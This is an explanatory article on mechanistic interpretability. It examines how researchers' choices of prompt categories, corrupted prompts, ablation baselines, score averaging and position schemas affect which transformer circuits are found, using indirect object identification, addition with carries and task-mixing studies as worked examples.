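# How the researcher's choice of input categories shapes which circuits get found

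## What is a circuit, and what inputs are used to find one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Training produces these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so researchers have to work backwards to learn how it does so. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, usually a small one, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or supplying the right name at the end of a sentence.

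To find a circuit, researchers need inputs that make the model show the behaviour they are studying. They write or collect prompts, usually with some way of sorting them in mind, even if they never use it in the analysis. The prompts and the way of sorting them both affect which circuit the researchers find.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token's position this vector starts a running total, the residual stream, and every later component adds something to it. The components come in two main kinds. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at a single position. Both read from the stream, compute something,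 and write the result back by adding it in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k. After the last layer, the network turns the total into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability.

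Because the stream is a plain sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 both directly and as processed by the layers in between. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every component in a position to read its output. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts its number of edges at 32,491. The number is so high because each head has three inputs, which together determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them, and edges to each input are counted separately. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and some of the edges between them.

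### One study from start to finish

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the routine that most circuit studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure of success, then decide how finely to divide the network. Finally, they remove as many edges as they can without losing the behaviour.

The best-known example of a task used to find a circuit is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues liked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. They wanted to find out whether GPT-2 small does anything like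 this.

They built the dataset from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots, and filled the slots with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Other groups have studied the same IOI task with different sentences. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, generates its IOI prompts from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places.

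Researchers pair each clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs only in the respect under study. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name repeats, and the model assigns Mary and John about the same probability. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so a component that responds only to the store or the apple has much the same activation on both prompts, and swapping one activation for the other has little effect on the output.

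The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components are found. If the second "John" becomes "Mary" instead, the right answer changes to John, but both sentences contain a repeated name, so the comparison misses a component that signals only that some name repeats. Mueller and colleagues list eight such variants for IOI and say that the counterfactual input (their term for the corrupted prompt) "defines the task to a large extent".

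**Patching and ablation.** To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution and watching the output. They can set its activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on its average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead set it to an average over many prompts. A third option is patching, which replaces the activation with its value on the corrupted prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer patching because the component then takes a value that actually occurs in the network.

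The same method can test a single edge. Researchers run the model on the Mary and John sentence, replace what one edge carries with its value from the Sally sentence, and measure how far the logit difference falls. Conmy and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called ACDC, which works back from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. On a task about which year can follow another, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Because every edge needs its own run of the model, ACDC takes a lot of computation, especially on larger models, which have far more edges.

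Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore estimate the effect of patching instead of measuring it. Their method, edge attribution patching or EAP, scores all the edges at once from two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v the score is

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

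where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇_v L is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as the input to v changes. In words, the score is how far the signal would move, times how strongly the output responds per unit of movement. If the signal would move by 2 and each unit costs 0.3 of logit difference, the edge scores 0.6.

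This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, so it can be wrong when the output doesn't. If the output responds very little to small changes around the clean prompt, the gradient is close to zero and the edge seems unimportant, even if swapping in the corrupted value would ruin the answer. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), which blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients at each blend. They found five steps enough. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's did, and sometimes far better. On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from slow, exact patching quickly passed 80%.

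Mueller and colleagues later found that EAP-IG performed best on average of the methods they compared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on their benchmark, highlights two further improvements: combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution is unstable.

Each prompt gives every edge a score. Researchers usually average these scores over the whole dataset, which reduces noise from individual examples, as Barez and colleagues explain. After averaging, an edge that matters a lot on half the prompts can have the same score as one that matters moderately on all of them. Some researchers have recently skipped averaging and looked for a circuit for one prompt at a time.

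Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores, because components that make the right answer less likely are still part of how the model works. They add edges from the top of the ranking until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed to reproduce at least 85% of it with 1 to 2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

The remaining step is to explain what the parts do. Wang and colleagues, who searched largely by hand before these scores existed, found 26 attention heads. Some signal that "John" has already occurred. Others use that signal to steer the last group of heads away from John, and the last group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output. This is close to simply crossing out the repeated name, but they also found heads that push the output away from the correct answer, and backup heads that take over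 the copying only when the usual ones are missing.

### Measuring a circuit and comparing two

The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. With m for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, G for the full model and "empty" for the model with every edge ablated, the formula is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

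In an invented but realistic example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.6 in favour of Mary. The difference is 0.1 when every edge is patched from the Sally sentence, and 2.9 when only the circuit's edges are left intact. Then f = (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour.

f can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads pushing the output towards John can give a larger logit difference in favour of Mary than the whole model does. With a difference of 3.95, it would score 1.1. If the edges it keeps mostly push the output towards John, the circuit does worse than no circuit, and a logit difference of −0.25 would give a score of −0.1.

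Mueller and colleagues say that whether a faithfulness score (f) of 1.1 is better than a score of 1 depends on what the circuit is for, so they use two measures. Both track f as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The first is the area under that curve, which gives credit for scores above 1. The second is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so overshooting counts against a circuit as much as falling short. They recommend the second for anyone who wants to know how the model itself does the task.

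Faithfulness is normally averaged over prompts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to evidence that a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on any given prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think this is mostly harmless. They find that the worst scores occur where the full model's own effect is small, so the formula divides by a small number. That explains the extreme scores, but it doesn't show that the rest of the variation is harmless. Some of it could come from prompts that the model handles differently.

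To compare two circuits, the simplest method is to count shared edges. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges the circuits have in common by the number found in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

Suppose two IOI templates each yield a circuit of 100 edges, and 60 edges appear in both. Together the circuits contain 140 different edges, so J = 60/140, or about 0.43. Circuits can therefore share well over half their edges and still have a J below 0.5.

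Overlap also treats all edges as equally important, though some matter more than others. Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the input to the first MLP layer is often crucial, so two circuits could overlap almost completely and still differ in that edge. They also recommend a transfer test, which measures how faithful a circuit found on one set of inputs is on another. Unlike overlap, transfer can differ by direction. Their circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital's country, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on naming categories.

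### Task, dataset, category and mechanism

The phrase "the IOI circuit" doesn't make clear what it is a circuit of, because it combines four things.

The task is an idea people have, in this case finishing a sentence with the person who receives something. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, note that circuit studies never specify a task formally and use a dataset in its place. The dataset is a finite list of prompts, and it may leave out whole parts of the task, such as passive sentences or scenes with three people. Categories are groups within the dataset, and the same prompts can be grouped in many ways. For example, IOI sentences can be divided by template or by whether Mary or John comes first, and the two divisions cut across each other. The mechanism is the computation the network performs. People choose the task, the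 data and the categories, but they have to discover the mechanism, and its boundaries may not match the ones they chose.

Three kinds of input category are common in this research. For addition problems, researchers separate sums that need a carry, like 27 + 45, from sums that don't, like 22 + 45. For language, they sort prompts by sentence template, and for board games, they divide positions by phase, such as opening, middlegame and endgame. People find these divisions natural because they learned them with arithmetic, grammar or the game itself, but a trained network may or may not compute differently across them.

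The usual procedure takes one dataset and returns one circuit, and as Rai and colleagues point out, no step in it tests whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. Wu and colleagues name several earlier studies that assumed a single circuit per task, and they consider the assumption mistaken. Splitting the data first doesn't settle the question either. If sums are split into those with a carry and those without, the procedure will return two circuits, but it would also return two if the sums were split at random by coin toss. The circuits from the random split probably wouldn't be identical, because even fresh samples of the same kind of prompt give somewhat different edges.

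## At which steps of a study do the categories affect the result?

Categories can affect which circuit is found even when the researcher never splits the data by them. A researcher who pools sums with and without a carry in one dataset still decides how many of each to include, what to compare each sum with, and which positions in two different sums count as the same. Each of these decisions can add edges to the circuit or remove them.

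### Which inputs go in, and how many of each

The program that generates the prompts often sets the proportion of each category, without anyone choosing it. If a researcher draws two-digit sums at random, about 45% have a carry out of the units column. Fewer than 5% have a carry that then passes through a tens column summing to nine, as in 47 + 55. If the model has a mechanism for that case alone, it contributes to few of the prompts, and Rai and colleagues warn that averaging over the whole dataset may only partly recover such rare mechanisms.

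Researchers also leave inputs out, usually the ones the model gets wrong. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, built their IOI datasets only from sentences that the model completed correctly. But for a test of gender bias, they kept only prompts on which a stereotype led the model to the wrong profession. The circuit they get from those prompts is a circuit for biased answers, and we can't tell from it alone which of its parts also work when the model answers correctly.

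The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, rules out more inputs. Rai and colleagues used only sums whose numbers are single tokens. Only one of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, represents most two- and three-digit numbers that way, so all their findings about addition come from that model and from short numbers.

### What averaging does to two categories

Averaging an edge's scores over all the prompts can hide the edge's effect on one category. In this invented example, there are two categories of input, A and B, and three edges. The researcher keeps the two edges whose average scores are furthest from zero.

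| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| e2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| e3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On A alone the circuit is e1 and e3, and on B alone it is e2 and e3. The 90/10 mixture gives the same circuit as A alone. It omits e2, B's main edge, and gives no sign that a tenth of the data worked differently. The 50/50 mixture gives e1 and e2 but loses e3, the only edge that both categories use. e2 enters the circuit as soon as B makes up more than 30% of the data.

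Keeping three edges would fix this example, but the result would be a single circuit with an unnecessary edge for every input.

Another edge, e4, scores 0.8 on A and −0.8 on B, so it pushes towards the right answer on A and away from it on B. It ranks second in each category alone. Its average is zero in the 50/50 mixture, where it comes last, and 0.64 in the 90/10 mixture, which is enough to displace e3.

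Averaging the absolute values would keep e4 in the circuit, but it would also raise the average of edges whose scores only fluctuate around zero, because their noise would no longer cancel. The median represents the minority category worse than the mean does, because when 90% of the data comes from A, each edge's median score is its score on A. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied how scores were combined, along with several other settings, and got many different circuits for a single task in GPT-2 small.

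Real data can look a lot like e1 and e2. Wu and colleagues scored 1,000 prompts one at a time on subject-verb agreement, which means choosing a verb form that matches a singular or plural subject. In GPT-2 small, the single-prompt circuits fell into two groups of templates with almost no edges in common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which also traces one circuit per prompt, reports that IOI circuits cluster by prompt format. Averaging over all the prompts hides both patterns.

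### Two tasks in one dataset

Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the categories are as different as possible. They took four tasks: IOI, two-number addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and the lettered box each is in, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. The model has to supply the object in that box. For each pair of tasks, they found three circuits, each using 600 prompts: one for each task and one for an even mixture of the two. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task separately.

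They ran all six pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only one on GPT-2 small, which gets no sums right and does poorly at entity binding. For addition and entity binding in Llama, with EAP-IG, the faithfulness scores were:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
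| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit is worse than no circuit at all on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit recovers little of addition. The mixed circuit does as well as the dedicated one on addition and better on entity binding. (A mixed circuit can beat a dedicated one because the edges with the highest individual scores aren't necessarily the best set.)

Rai and colleagues then checked which of the mixed circuit's edges were also in the single-task circuits. They found 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the mixed circuit was mostly a combination of parts of the two single-task circuits, rather than a general mechanism that the separate searches had missed. Across all the task pairs, models, methods and proportions they tried, 88 to 99% of a mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of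 the single-task circuits.

All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit (the 28% and the 15%), yet it scores the same 0.92. Each circuit keeps 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000, which seems to be far more than two-number addition needs. A circuit that large has room for two mechanisms, unlike the two-edge circuit in the invented example.

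A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence for a single mechanism. Faithfulness measures whether the edges in the circuit are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on each prompt. Edges that matter only for box prompts do little harm on addition prompts, and vice versa, so a circuit made of two mechanisms can pass on both. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, which doesn't show that it has only one mechanism. Comparing the circuit with the single-task circuits reveals the mixture, but a researcher can do this only after thinking to split the data.

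The result held up fairly well. With EAP-IG, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks across all ten combinations of model and task pair. Single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. Exact patching of every edge showed the same pattern on the one pair where Rai and colleagues could feasibly run it.

With EAP, the cruder method, it appeared in seven of nine cases. In one of the two exceptions, again addition and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so in effect it covered only addition. Mixing can merge two mechanisms or drop one, and which happens may depend on the scoring method.

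The proportions mattered less than the invented example suggests, at least at this circuit size. Rai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10%. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on sequence completion alone had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit recovered 88% of what a dedicated IOI circuit does, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. For most pairs of tasks, a balanced mixture isn't needed, but a rare kind of sum would make up much less than 30% of the data.

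### What each prompt is compared with

Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's importance varies with how the researcher draws both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so it isn't a fixed property of the component. For example, the first factor in the formula for edge attribution patching is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts. If the outputs are the same, the score is zero, however much the model relies on the component.

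The same clean prompt can therefore give different circuits, depending on whether the other prompt in the pair belongs to the same category. Suppose a researcher pairs the clean prompt 27 + 45 with 38 + 26. Both sums have a carry, so a component that only signals a carry has the same output on both, and its edges score zero. If the researcher instead pairs 27 + 45 with 22 + 45, which has no carry, that component's output changes and its edges can score highly. Components that only read the 45 now drop out of the circuit, because both prompts contain it.

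Rai and colleagues paired their sums at random. In their printed example, 10 + 50 paired with 27 + 13, only the second sum requires a carry. For entity binding, they changed only the box letter in the question and kept the list of objects the same. A component that reads only the list therefore can't score in entity binding, whereas almost any component that reads a number can score in addition. The circuits in their mixing experiment thus differ in the type of comparison as well as in the task, and the difference in comparison may explain some of the gap between the circuits.

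To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then give the letter that goes with it. To separate these steps, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of corrupted prompts that swaps the correct letter and another that swaps the correct content. A component that recognises the right content should matter mainly in the second set, and one that ties content to a letter should show up in the first.

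Pairing also limits which inputs a study can use, because the two prompts normally need the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the need for such pairs as the drawback of patching in values from another prompt.

**Comparing two sets of prompts.** Some methods use a whole contrast set in place of individual pairs. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for circuits that they can use to steer a model, for example away from toxic text. Their nodes are features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, has picked out. Only a few features are active on any given text. An edge joins two features in successive layers of the study if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar enough. Each edge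 gets the score

S = P(edge | target prompts) − P(edge | contrast prompts)

where P is the share of prompts on which the edge occurs. Saadatinia and colleagues keep the top 30 edges, provided that S is above 0.05.

One experiment on the model Gemma-2-2B kept the target prompts fixed, changed only the contrast set, and compared the resulting circuits. For toxicity, using a second sample of harmless prompts from the same source produced a circuit whose overlap with the original (Jaccard index) was 0.82. The overlap fell to 0.36 with Wikipedia text as the contrast and 0.07 with general web text. Steering with the web-text contrast still lowered the average toxicity score by 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the original contrast. The steering vector is an average over the directions of all the features in the circuit, so quite different features can produce a similar vector.

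For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, Wikipedia and web text gave circuits that shared no edges with the original, and steering had no effect. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, but the replacement texts aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edge for handling the multiple-choice format occurs on 95% of the target prompts, 94% of other multiple-choice questions and no Wikipedia text. Its S is 0.01 against the other questions and 0.95 against Wikipedia. An edge for agreeing with the user occurs on 50% of the target prompts, 20% of the other questions and no Wikipedia text, so its S is 0.3 against the other questions and 0.5 against Wikipedia. The agreement edge therefore ranks higher when the comparison is other multiple-choice questions, but the format edge ranks higher when it is Wikipedia, and edges like it can then fill all 30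 places.

Ordinary variation between samples accounts for part of the drop. Even a new contrast sample from the same source gave an overlap of only 0.20 for sycophancy and cut the effect of steering from 0.070 to 0.014. The edges in this method also represent which features occur together, which Saadatinia and colleagues treat as an approximation of causation. But the complete failure with unmatched text is hard to explain by sampling, because two circuits from random redraws of the matched prompts had an overlap of 0.58 and both could steer the model.

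### What mean ablation leaves in place

Haklay and colleagues could have designed the corrupted prompt for their gender-bias prompts in several ways, and each would have favoured different components. They avoided this choice by using mean ablation, which needs no corrupted prompt. But mean ablation averages activations over a reference set, and the choice of that set has much the same effect as the choice of corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues explain that replacing an activation with its average removes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves whatever is constant.

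Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In every IOI sentence, one name occurs twice, and this repetition is one of the main things the circuit has to detect. If they had averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, the ablated components would still have carried the information that a name was repeated.

"Interpretability in the Wild" computes a separate average activation for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. This keeps grammatical information unrelated to indirect object identification (IOI), as intended. It also keeps everything else that is constant within a template, even if the circuit leaves out the components that compute it.

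Ablating a component by replacing its output with the average within each template can't reveal a component that only distinguishes templates. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every sentence of one template and 1 on every sentence of another. Replacing its output with the average for each template changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant. If the researcher instead uses the average over both templates, which is 3, the output changes on every prompt and disrupts any later component that depends on it. If GPT-2 small first recognises the type of sentence and then processes each type differently, averaging within templates would leave the recognition step out of the circuit, and the circuit could look less dependent on the template than the model is.

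Averaging across templates isn't clearly better. A mean over verbs and names may be a value the component never produces on a real sentence, so the damage from substituting it may not reflect what the component does.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tie the choice of ablation to how the researcher defines the task. Zero ablation is the right choice if the IOI circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name at all, because it removes their contribution too. Mean ablation suits a researcher who assumes that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks which one.

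Whether an edge counts as part of a circuit can depend on whether the test sets it to zero or patches in its value from another input. One example is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are an x. The only information the model uses from one of its edges is the position of each token, which is the same on every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge is included in the circuit. Patching in the value from another input changes nothing the model uses, so the edge is left out.

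Conmy and colleagues counted it as part of the correct circuit but searched by patching, and their algorithms appeared to miss it. Miller and colleagues used patching to define the correct circuit too, and scored edges directly in all three algorithms. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The size of the reference set also affects how faithful a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they enlarged the set. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference, but the same circuit scores above 100% under other reasonable choices of what to ablate and what to replace it with. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers might have included different edges if they had seen scores like these.

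The reference set could in principle be much wider. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a strict standard under which a component counts as irrelevant only if any value it took on the pretraining data can replace its current one. No template would be constant across such data. This standard was much harder to meet than mean ablation, so the study used mean ablation instead.

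### Lining up positions in different prompts

To average over prompts, researchers also have to decide which positions correspond. Automatic methods commonly avoid this decision by adding up an edge's scores over all positions. This causes the same problem as with e4, but within a single prompt, because an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small once with this cancellation and once without. The top 1% of edges differed by 17%, compared with 4% between rankings that used the same method on different samples.

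Adding up scores also favours edges with small effects at many positions over edges with one large effect. A similar comparison for this error again gave a difference of about 17%.

Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position and includes the edges that carry information from one position to another. The first test used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were just as faithful. Much of the reduction comes from including an edge only at the positions where it matters, instead of at every position.

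That dataset was easy because every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had picked by hand five roles that occur in all their templates: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention, and the last token. Haklay and colleagues extend this idea to prompts of varying length with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. The span "Subject" can be "War" in one prompt and the longer "Black Plague" in another. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of its scores over the tokens in them, averaged over prompts.

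A schema is thus a further set of categories, for parts of a prompt instead of whole prompts, and somebody has to write it. Haklay and colleagues compared three sources:

- people who knew the task
- a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw only the prompts
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a mask showing which tokens most affect the output of the model under study

In the automatic versions, Claude drafted three schemas from different samples of the data and merged them into one. Haklay and colleagues repeated this if the result didn't fit at least 80% of the sampled prompts. Claude then labelled the full dataset. A run counted as successful if, in at least 90% of the labelled prompts, every token was in exactly one span and the spans were in the right order. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B couldn't meet these thresholds.

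All three kinds of schema gave smaller circuits than ignoring position did, at the same faithfulness, which is how often the circuit and the full model produce the same next token. The schemas made with the mask did about as well as the human ones, and those made without it did somewhat worse. On the year task, the human schemas and the masked schema both split the starting year into its first two digits and its last two. Claude without the mask put all four digits in one span, which is a natural way to read a date. The model's answer depends mainly on the last two digits, and the small circuits from this schema were less faithful.

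In one case, IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas slightly outperformed the human one. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human roles came from work on GPT-2 small and may not suit a different model. They say there is no gold standard for schemas, so the only way to choose between two is to see which produces better circuits.

Schemas also restrict the choice of inputs. Every prompt must have the same spans in the same order, so a researcher whose dataset mixes two orders must split it before the search begins, even if the model processes both orders the same way.

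### Naming the parts

After finding a circuit, researchers normally describe what its components do based on the inputs they used to find it. Wang and colleagues noticed that three heads attended strongly to the right name, with an average attention probability of 0.59. They then tested whether these heads copy the names they attend to, and found that they did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called them Name Mover Heads. This is good evidence of copying, but the test used only names. A head that copies any word it attends to would also have passed, and researchers studying places or objects would have given it a different label.

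The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains induction heads, which earlier researchers had described as continuing repeated sequences. In IOI sentences, these heads help to signal that John has already appeared. Wang and colleagues took this as a warning that a component's best-known function isn't always its only one.

Pooled data make labelling harder, because a component may do one thing for addition and another for boxes. Splitting the data can also lead to wrong labels. Suppose a researcher divides sums by whether they have a carry, and a component appears only in the circuit for sums with one. That component may be responding to large digits rather than to the carry, because sums with a carry tend to have larger digits. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs sums like 29 + 40, which has a 9 and no carry, and 25 + 45, which has a carry and no digit above 5.

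## How have carry categories shaped accounts of addition?

When people add on paper, a column sometimes carries a one to the column on its left. Many researchers who study how transformers add have sorted their sums by whether columns carry, or by some refinement of this rule. Addition makes it easy to see how the choice of categories affects a finding, because anyone can check the answers and count the sums in each category.

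### A one-layer model that misses distant carries

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a separate token, and the model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the highest digit first, although that digit can depend on a carry from the units.

To guide their analysis, the researchers listed sub-tasks that any correct method has to perform. Base Add adds the two digits in a column and keeps the last digit of the result, so 7 and 5 give 2. Make Carry 1 marks whether the two digits sum to at least ten on their own. Make Sum 9 marks columns whose digits sum to exactly nine, because such a column passes on a carry only if it receives one. For each answer digit, they sorted the training sums into three non-overlapping groups: those that need only Base Add, those that also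 need a carry from the next column, and those where the carry has passed through a column that sums to nine. The model's error fell first on the Base Add group and then on the simple carries, but stayed erratic on the third group throughout training.

Quirke and Barez found three attention heads that look at three neighbouring columns. For each digit of the answer, one head does Base Add on that digit's column, another classifies the next column to the right as a carry, a nine or neither, and the third checks whether the column beyond that carries. The evidence is strongest for the Base Add head. On sums without carries, ablating it raised the loss (the error measure used in training) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each of the 60 combinations of the heads' outputs, but they didn't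 test this.

The neat match between heads and sub-tasks comes partly from the choice of model. Models with two or four heads also learned to add, but in the two-head model one head attended to several digit pairs at once, and in the four-head model two heads attended to the same pairs. Quirke and Barez chose the three-head model because it separated the tasks most clearly.

A method that looks only two columns to the right misses any carry from further away. In 445 + 555, the units sum to 10 and the other two columns sum to 9 each, so the carry should pass through both and give 1000. To compute the thousands digit, the method checks only the hundreds and tens. Neither column carries on its own, so the method adds no carry. The method's pseudocode, followed literally, outputs 0000. The trained model did have high loss on sums like this one, although it handled 45 + 55, where the carry crosses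 only one nine.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later described the one-layer model more simply, as using only Base Add and the yes-or-no carry. In their example, the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901. Those two sub-tasks alone produce that answer, whereas the 2023 pseudocode gives 0001.

The error rate helps to decide between the two descriptions. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more. The probability of a carry followed by two pairs that sum to 9 is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0045, and in a five-digit sum this can start in three places. A model that misses only these carries would fail on 1.35% of random sums. A model with only the yes-or-no carry would also fail whenever a carry crosses a single pair that sums to 9, or on about 17% of sums in total. When Quirke and colleagues retrained a one-layer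 model, it got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or 1.26%. If they drew those sums at random, the model must have had some way of handling a pair that sums to 9, as described in the 2023 account.

### A third label for columns that sum to nine

The later study puts the nine into the carry label itself. Quirke and colleagues give each column one of three labels:

- 0 (no carry) if its digits sum to 8 or less
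- 1 (carry) if they sum to 10 or more
- U (uncertain) if they sum to 9

A units column that sums to 9 gets 0, because nothing can arrive from its right. A rule called TriAdd combines the label X of one column with the label Y of what lies to its right:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

In words, a definite label stands, and an uncertain one takes its value from the right. For 555 + 448 this gives:

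| Column | Digits | Sum | Label | Carry it passes on | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | 9 + 1, so 0 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | 9 + 1, so 0 |

The hundreds column passes on a one, so the thousands digit is 1 and the answer is 1003.

A transformer reads these columns in the opposite order, and TriAdd works in that order too. After the hundreds, the label for the thousands digit is U. It stays U after the tens, because TriAdd(U, U) = U, and becomes 1 after the units, because TriAdd(U, 1) = 1. If the second number had been 443, the label would have become 0 after the units, and the sum would have been 998.

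Testing a model on random sums is unlikely to reveal that it lacks this third category. The probability that a carry from the units crosses four columns that each sum to nine is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 4.5 in 100,000. A model that failed on all of these sums and no others would score 99.9955%, and a test of 1,000 random sums would probably include none of them. These sums are just as rare in random training data, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of their training data to include more rare cases. For addition, they changed digits so that more columns summed to nine.

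They trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions. For five-digit sums, this test would catch a model that can't carry across four nines, since a million random sums contain about 45 such cases. The test is less strict for longer numbers. In 13-digit sums, a carry crosses six or more nines only about three times in a million, so a model that always failed there could still pass.

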